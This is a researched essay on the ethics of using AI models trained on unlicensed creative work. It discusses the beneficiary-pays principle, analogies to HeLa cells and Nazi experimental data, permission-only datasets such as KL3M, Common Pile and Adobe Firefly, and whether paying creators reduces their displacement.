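Philosophers call Butt's view the beneficiary pays principle, and many reject it. In *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, Huseby (2015) thinks the principle is implausible in general and should be abandoned. Huseby grants that beneficiaries often have good reasons to do what it requires, but thinks many of those reasons are unrelated to having benefited. In *On corrective and distributive requirements*, Fornaroli argues that the principle can be defended only as a rule about fair shares, not as a way of correcting a wrong.

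Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* describes an objection from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. If keeping a benefit undermines your condemnation of the wrong behind it, then a victim who lets you keep it seems to undermine her own condemnation too. Victims would then have a duty to accept repayment, which nobody believes. By the same reasoning, a poet who wants nothing to do with chatbots would have to take the student's money.

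Butt's defenders can answer that the person who holds a claim may waive it. If your neighbour refuses your £200 out of pride, he isn't approving of what his enemy did. Your offer also shows that you take the wrong seriously.

Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, examine the main doubts about the principle, mostly as it applies to climate change, and conclude that it survives them. One doubt is that beneficiaries may have a duty to give something up simply because they are better off than others through luck rather than merit. Barry and Kirby reply with the example of a law firm whose senior members hold women back, so that some men win promotions they would otherwise have missed, even if they never knew why. If the men's duty came from good luck, they could discharge it by helping any unlucky person, but most of us think they owe something to the women at the firm.

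If that is right, the student can't settle matters by giving $100 to a donkey sanctuary. In *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, Duus-Otterström calls the principle "source sensitive", because it matters that the student's gain and the author's loss come from the same act.

Barry and Kirby also defend a second way of measuring benefits, which would make the principle more demanding. They suggest that people can count as benefiting if the wrong caused something good for them, whether or not they are better off overall. For example, some white-owned businesses in South Africa said that they would have done better without apartheid. Even if that is true, they still profited from apartheid, and it would be odd to excuse them. By this measure, a free user has gained something after all, because books used without payment helped to produce the answers she gets.

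That may be the right way to judge a business that prospered under apartheid, but it is hard to use for setting an amount. If a student's essay is slightly better because a model was trained on several million books, we can't work out from that what the student should pay. Butt's comparison with a fair world at least gives an upper limit, which is probably low for most users.

### A card company and its illustrator

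The student's aim in using the model may matter as much as what she gains. In *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, Goodin and Pasternak argue that people who can't avoid a benefit still do wrong if they intend, in certain ways, to profit from the wrong that produced it. Pasternak had earlier argued that people who accept a benefit they could have refused should have to give it up and be penalized as well.

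Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, thinks such a penalty would apply to too many people. In one of his examples, a director has made a film about heroic soldiers hunting terrorists. Just before its release there is a real attack, angry crowds fill the cinemas, and the director gets rich. He could have turned the money down, but few people would punish him for keeping it. Unterreiner proposes that what voluntary beneficiaries owe should depend on their motives, since it is worse to use other people's suffering to make money than to profit from it as a side effect of doing something else.

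The student pays for help with her essay and does not intend for authors to go unpaid. She would get the same help even if the developer had paid them all. She owes no penalty, and at most a share of her small gain.

Suppose a greetings-card company used to pay an illustrator £300 a design and now generates its pictures. Most of its saving comes from the generator's speed, and it would save nearly as much with one whose developer had paid artists. That part of the saving doesn't depend on any wrong in the training, though it may be hard on the illustrator. But suppose the company can choose between two equally good services, one costing £30 a month because its developer pays artists and the other £10 because its developer doesn't. If the finance director picks the second for that reason, the company is using the artists' loss as a means to save £20 a month. It should give up at least the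 £20, and on Pasternak's view rather more.

If the company also asks a contractor to train a generator on the illustrator's old designs without her agreement, it is ordering unlicensed training as well as benefiting from it.

The illustrator has lost £9,000 a year in commissions. She starts using a generator for backgrounds, takes on more work, and earns back £4,000. Some of her friends call this a betrayal of other artists. By Butt's test she owes nothing, because she is still £5,000 worse off than if nobody had built the generator. *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, an article on the ethics of war, supports a similar conclusion. It argues that a benefit doesn't count morally against someone if it only reduces a wrongful harm to them. Losing commissions to a machine may not be wrongful in itself, so that argument may cover only the part of her loss that comes from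 the unpaid use of her pictures. Butt's test covers the rest of her loss, at least until the generator makes her richer than she was before.

Her case also shows why users shouldn't be blamed as a group. Many of the people with the best claims against developers now have to compete with the developers' customers, and some can compete only by using the models too.

### Henrietta Lacks and Dachau

Scientists have faced the question of using wrongly obtained material before. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black patient with cervical cancer, without asking whether they could use them for research. She died later that year. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to keep dividing in the laboratory. Researchers all over the world used them, including in work on the polio vaccine, and companies sold them. Her family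 did not find out for more than twenty years.

Lacks's case closely resembles that of training data in several ways. In both, somebody took material without asking, it could be copied without limit, and it became useful to thousands of people who had no part in taking it. Hardly anyone thinks a child wronged Lacks by getting the polio vaccine. The cases also differ. A piece of someone's body is more intimate than a published thriller, and Lacks's cells never competed with her for work. She was also one person with a known family, whereas a model is trained on material from millions of people.

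Most scientists kept using HeLa cells. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health agreed with the Lacks family that two family members would help decide who could see the cells' genetic sequence, and that researchers who used it would acknowledge Lacks. In 2020 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose scientists had long used the cells, gave a six-figure sum to a foundation in her name. Her estate sued Thermo Fisher, a company that had sold products made with the cells, and they settled in 2023. Users could have done something for the family earlier, but most waited until a bestselling book had made the story famous.

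People have asked the same question about data from Nazi experiments, where the wrong was far worse. Doctors at Dachau put prisoners into tanks of ice water to find out how long German airmen might survive in the sea, and killed dozens of them. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia in Minnesota, wanted to use the results because no one could ethically repeat the experiments. His supporters said the data might save lives, while his opponents said using the data would give the experiments a respectability they should never have. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger showed that the records were too unreliable to have much scientific value.

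Copying an author's book is not in the same moral category as torture and murder. The comparison shows only that refusing to use something can't undo how it was obtained. The victims at Dachau could not be repaid, so the argument was about respect for the dead, but most of the authors whose books trained today's models are alive and can still be paid. Nobody was going to run more experiments at Dachau because Pozos cited the old ones. A developer with more customers, however, has more reason to train another model in the same way, so in that respect a user of AI has more to worry about than Pozos did.

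### What should users do?

Giving up AI is the most obvious response and the one that does least for authors. If the student cancels her subscription, the novelist in Lagos gets nothing. Some uses are wrong whatever happened in training, such as selling pictures as the work of a living artist who never made them, and people should simply avoid those. In other cases abstaining is a reasonable choice that nobody has a duty to make. Burkett (2025), in *Why My Students Shouldn’t Use AI*, bans generative AI from class partly because of what it does to creators, and a teacher can fairly do that where students don't need it. (There are also objections to chatbots in education that have nothing to do with authors. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, defend the view that students have a duty to develop their own abilities, which would hold even if every writer had been paid.)

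Avoiding generative AI completely is also getting harder. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*, by a group of academics, objects that Microsoft Office now includes chatbots and that staff and students had no say in this. Someone who opens a document and finds an assistant already there has done very little to accept it.

Paying is more useful to authors, but the student can't send a fraction of a cent to each of several million people, and the developer should pay before she does. If she wants to give up her small gain, she could buy some new books by living writers or give to a fund for writers in need. This wouldn't settle the developer's debt to anyone. Goodin and Barry suggest that public money could make up what beneficiaries can't return, which is roughly what a levy would do. The card company has fewer excuses, since it saves more and knows at least one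 illustrator. It could keep commissioning some of its designs from her.

Users can also be open about what they did. Douglas Portmore, who edits the philosophy journal *Ethics*, has proposed guidelines for its authors, reprinted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. Under these, authors should acknowledge help from AI, and if a chatbot gives them an idea, they should look for the person who had it first and cite them. Acknowledging the chatbot is honest towards readers but does nothing for the people whose work is in the training data. Finding and citing the human source gives that person credit, and a user can try to do this even when the developer doesn't know whose work shaped the answer.

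People who buy for thousands of others have a stronger duty, which is to press developers to pay. De Fine Licht points out that AI companies depend on universities for their future staff and care what students think of them, so universities may have heavier responsibilities than other customers. A university negotiating a contract could ask what the developer trained on, whom it paid, and what it intends to do about the rest. Twenty universities asking together would be better still. The student, who can't negotiate with OpenAI herself, can sign a petition asking her university to do so.

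Most members of the public whom Loakman and Lin surveyed opposed training without consent, and many of them probably use chatbots. On Butt's view, this isn't hypocritical as long as they are willing to do something about the wrong, such as paying slightly more for a model whose developer had paid its sources. It would be harder to defend someone who opposed such training but then voted against a levy because it would raise the price.

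Anyone choosing between models should count how the developers obtained their training data as one reason among others. The student may reasonably give more weight to whether a model gets the chemistry of river pollution right. The card company already compares suppliers on price and delivery, and could also ask what each one paid the artists. If a generator trained with permission can draw a good enough birthday cake, the company has little excuse for choosing one trained without it to save £20 a month.

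## Would a model trained only with permission escape the objection?

The card company could buy such a generator today. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, sells one called Firefly, and says collecting pictures from the web without permission isn't fair to creators. Researchers have built language models on similar principles. If the objection is only about how developers got their data, these models should escape it. But illustrators may mind losing commissions to Firefly almost as much as losing them to Midjourney.

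### A loggers' handbook and an old law dictionary

The strictest large collection of text is KL3M, which Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz describe in *The KL3M Data Project* (2025). It contains over 132 million documents from 16 sources. They accept a document if it never had copyright protection, if it has since entered the public domain, or if its licence lets developers train on it and sell the result. The collection includes a 1951 government handbook for loggers, and it has the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* because recent editions are still under copyright.

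Only the last of these tests involves anyone's permission, and few of the sources rely on that test. Most are American court rulings, regulations and other official papers, which nobody has a right to withhold. Inventors who describe their work in patents haven't agreed to AI training either. Few would mind, but "permission-only" is an imprecise name for a model trained on such documents.

Bommarito and colleagues leave out Wikipedia, whose contributors allow reuse if the user gives credit and shares any adapted version on the same terms. When they asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, how a developer could comply, it told them a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough. Since nobody can reliably say which articles shaped a model's answer, the researchers concluded that developers can't reasonably comply.

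Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Their eight-terabyte collection draws on 30 sources, including Wikipedia, research papers, software, British parliamentary debates and books published before 1929. They accept licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, and reject those that forbid commercial use or adaptation. EleutherAI, one of the groups involved, had earlier released the Pile, which contained Books3. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* presents the new collection as the Pile's successor and says it took two years to put together.

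Much of that time went on checking licence labels. People often post work they don't own under an open licence, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They rejected several existing datasets for this reason and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They admit some mislabelled text may remain. They transcribed the videos with Whisper, a program OpenAI had trained on audio from the web, so the project still relied on the kind of tool it was meant to replace.

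Most open licences cover "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". Someone who put an article under such a licence in 2008 wasn't thinking about chatbots, but they expressly allowed uses that nobody had invented yet. That gives permission for training, provided the developer keeps to the licence's conditions. The nurse in Leeds never agreed to anything like that when she posted about her father. People who choose a licence now can do so with AI in mind, and *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (Harris, 2026) introduces advice from Creative Commons on how to do it.

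### The photographers behind Firefly

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, which was trained on more than a billion images. Adobe licensed some of them from rightsholders and took others from openly licensed datasets and public-domain collections. It also used private datasets whose suppliers it doesn't name. Adobe says it didn't crawl the web.

Many of the pictures used to train Firefly come from Adobe Stock, where photographers and illustrators sell licences to their work. Adobe says its existing terms with these contributors allowed training, and it offers no opt-out. Since 2023 it has paid them a yearly bonus at its own discretion. The 2026 bonus depended on how much of a contributor's work Adobe had considered for training and how often customers had licensed it that year. Adobe also lowered the minimum payout from $25 to $1 for three months,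 which suggests many bonuses are small.

These contributors are better off than artists whose pictures a developer scraped, because they chose to do business with Adobe and get something in return. But a photographer who uploaded her portfolio in 2015 to sell prints and licences had no chance to negotiate over training, and Adobe alone now decides what using her work for training is worth. Her agreement meets the legal standard for permission more easily than the moral one.

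AI-generated pictures on Adobe Stock count towards the bonus too. If a contributor made one with a generator whose developer had scraped the web, Firefly may benefit indirectly from the scraping. By November 2026, Firefly was also the name of a studio where customers could use what Adobe (2026) calls "top industry AI models" alongside Adobe's own. Creative Bloq's *Adobe Firefly was supposed to be the safe AI option* asks whether it still is. A card company that cares about training data has to check which model it has selected within Firefly.

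### What the nurse's blog was good for

Kandpal and colleagues tested their collection by training a language model called Comma on it. The fairest comparison is with models that have the same number of weights, 7 billion, and that developers trained on the same amount of text, 2 trillion tokens. The model's own page, *Comma v0.1-2T*, gives these scores:

| Model | Training text | Average of 11 tests | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Writing code (HumanEval) |
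|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | Open | 57.4 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | Unlicensed | 55.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | Unlicensed | 58.8 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| OLMo Twin | Unlicensed | 51.6 | 73.4 | 18.2 |

Comma is competitive overall but does badly on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that scores on this test depend heavily on personal blogs and on writing about hobbies and sports, which their collection mostly lacks. This is some evidence that the nurse, the football fan and millions of others like them together gave developers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

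The bigger problem, which comparisons at equal budgets don't show, is the limited supply of open text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team had to use some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, a model of about the same size, on 36 trillion tokens, and it beat Comma on most tests. The Decoder reports that the collection would have to grow substantially before models trained on it could compete with the biggest commercial ones.

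That hasn't happened yet. In February 2026, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a newer model trained on the Common Pile. It has 1.8 billion weights and does better than other permission-only models of its size, but worse than Comma. The leading commercial models of 2026 are much more capable than either. The gap may be smaller for image models, since Adobe has a billion pictures. But Adobe's decision to offer other companies' models alongside its own suggests that Firefly doesn't satisfy every customer.

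### Two identical birthday cakes

Suppose this gap closes, and the card company can choose between two generators that draw the same birthday cake at the same price. One developer scraped the web, including the portfolio of the illustrator who had designed the company's cards. The other trained only on pictures by artists who had agreed and been properly paid, and the illustrator wasn't one of them. The company stops commissioning her whichever generator it picks.

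| Her complaint | Scraped generator | Licensed generator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked to use my pictures | Remains | Gone |
| Nobody paid me for using them | Remains | Gone |
| It may have memorised one of them | Remains | Gone |
| Customers can get pictures in my style | Remains | Weaker, though it may have learned the style from her imitators |
| I have lost £9,000 a year in commissions | Remains | Remains |
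| Beginners can no longer get a start in the trade | Remains | Remains |

A model trained only with permission would escape the complaints about sourcing but not those about displacement. Her lost income therefore can't be what made the scraping wrong, as Shoemaker also concluded from the case of the weavers and power looms. A developer who pays for every picture still hasn't answered her complaint about lost income, which is her most expensive one.

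In practice the two complaints are harder to separate, because getting permission takes time. If the licensed generator would have arrived three years after the scraped one, the illustrator would have kept £27,000 in commissions in the meantime. That part of her loss comes from how the first developer got its data.

Permission can also fail to protect the people who give it. Suppose a developer offers 1,000 illustrators £500 a year each for their portfolios. No single portfolio makes any difference to the generator, and each illustrator will lose £9,000 a year if it gets built. So each is £500 better off signing, whatever the others do. But if they all sign, each ends up £8,500 a year worse off than if all had refused. Nobody lied to them or forced them, but it would be odd to say they agreed to lose their livelihoods. A union negotiating for all of them could have protected them better than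 individual consent did.

Some evidence suggests that creators are already losing income. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain in 2025, and 39 per cent said that generative AI had already reduced what they earned. Novelists who had lost money may have been more likely to reply, and writers can't easily know why a book sold badly or a commission never came. Online job posts for writing and image work also fell after the first generators appeared, and that evidence doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Neither kind of evidence can show how much of the loss a permission-only model would have caused. Adobe has a commercial interest in the software, and *How Adobe is protecting its creatives from AI theft* (Fear, 2026) reports that its senior vice president Karen Robinson doesn't see AI replacing people.

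### Lena loses her customers

In November 2026, four researchers at American universities argued in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that paying creators could worsen displacement rather than soften it.

They imagine a platform that sells pictures by two creators, whom we can call Hugo and Lena. Hugo's are better. The platform also sells pictures from a generator trained on both. Customers have different tastes, and each buys whatever is worth most to them:

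value of a creator's picture = its quality − its price − its distance from the customer's taste

value of an AI picture = its quality − its price − the effort of prompting

In the main version, prompting takes no effort, and the generator can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for pictures by either creator and another for AI pictures.

At first, the platform pays nothing for training, and anyone who sells there has to allow it. Lena stays only if her share of her own sales covers her costs. If she leaves, she takes her pictures out of the training data, and the generator gets worse. The platform therefore keeps the creators' prices low enough for her to sell just enough pictures to stay.

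Now a new law makes the platform share its AI revenue with the creators. Lena's share can cover her costs even if she sells nothing, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of the creators' pictures, and customers move to the generator, which earns the platform more per sale.

The paper's formulas give the following results for one of its examples, if we assume 1,000 customers and a price unit of £100. Creators get 30 per cent of the revenue from their own pictures, and under the new law they also split 30 per cent of the AI revenue equally.

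| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | £35 | £62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | £55 | £55 |
| Customers who buy from Lena | 49 | 0 |
| Customers who buy from Hugo | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who buy AI pictures | 602 | 925 |
| Lena's income before costs | £516 | £7,631 |
| Hugo's income before costs | £3,675 | £9,038 |

Lena loses every customer she had but earns nearly fifteen times as much. The paper's title is accurate if displacement means losing work, but not if it means losing income. Buyers are worse off because they pay more for the creators' pictures. Lena is better off if she took pictures for the money, but she may have wanted people to choose them.

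This is all theoretical, and it assumes Lena can take her training data with her if she leaves. If the platform keeps the right to use her old pictures forever, it has less reason to protect her sales, even when it pays her nothing. Most developers of language models also have less reason to protect the sales of the people whose work they train on. Anthropic, for example, doesn't set the price of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* and doesn't need her to stay on a platform.

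The result can also fail on a picture platform. If prompting takes enough effort, some customers go back to Lena. If the platform pays creators according to how much their pictures improve the generator, and Lena's improve it very little, her payment may not cover her costs. Adobe's bonus depends partly on sales, so a contributor who loses all her customers may not get the income that keeps Lena going in the example. The paper gives stock-picture companies a good reason to think carefully about how they pay people, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to leave novelists unpaid.

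### Flour for a new bakery

Some critics of licensing worry less about creators than about who could still build AI. Open Future observes that licensing is mainly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. Adobe fits this pattern because it ran a picture library before it built its image generator, Firefly, and a start-up doesn't have such a library. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, 100,000 novels would cost $500 million. That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate, but fifty times the budget of a start-up with $10 million.

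Disclosure requirements can have the same effect. A California bill, A.B. 412, would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it. Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list that developers could check, and that the bill would lock in the power of the largest AI companies.

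The obvious reply is that being poor doesn't entitle anyone to take things. A new bakery has to pay for flour even though a supermarket can afford it more easily. Bommarito and colleagues doubt that fair payment would slow AI down much, given how much people are investing in it. The Copyright Alliance describes the market for AI licences as "robust and expanding". But a list of deals between big companies doesn't show that a small company could make them, and the investment has mostly gone to a few developers.

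The worry about concentration is a reason to choose a form of payment that small developers can afford, not to abandon payment. A levy of 1 per cent of revenue would cost a start-up with sales of $1 million only $10,000, while Anthropic would pay $680 million. Openly licensed text is even better for small developers because it is free. Governments that want more competition in AI could fund more openly licensed text, for instance by buying the rights to old textbooks and releasing them to everyone.

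### A ship in a storm

Developers often say they had no choice. In evidence to a British House of Lords committee, published in January 2024, OpenAI said it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. It later told the White House, in a letter that Bommarito and colleagues quote, that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones had no fair use.

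The claim about copyrighted material may well be true, but it doesn't justify training without permission, because the Common Pile is full of copyrighted material whose owners gave permission. To defend what they did, developers have to show that they needed *unlicensed* work.

Comma shows that nobody needs to take text without permission to build a useful small model, so a developer who wants software to sort invoices or suggest lines of code can't plead necessity. It doesn't show that anyone could have built a leading model without doing so. Its design is also based on Meta's Llama models, so we can't tell how far the field would have got by now if everyone had asked first. Developers of leading models can therefore still plead necessity, at least for the scattered web pages whose owners they couldn't have found. The defence is weaker for novels, because they could have offered the publishers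 money.

Even a successful defence of necessity doesn't remove the duty to pay for the damage. In November 1905, a violent storm hit Duluth, Minnesota, while a steamship was unloading at a private dock. Leaving would have been reckless, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock. In 1910, the state's supreme court agreed that the crew had done the right thing, but still made the ship's owners pay $500 for the damage. OpenAI faced no comparable emergency, only the risk that a competitor would beat it.
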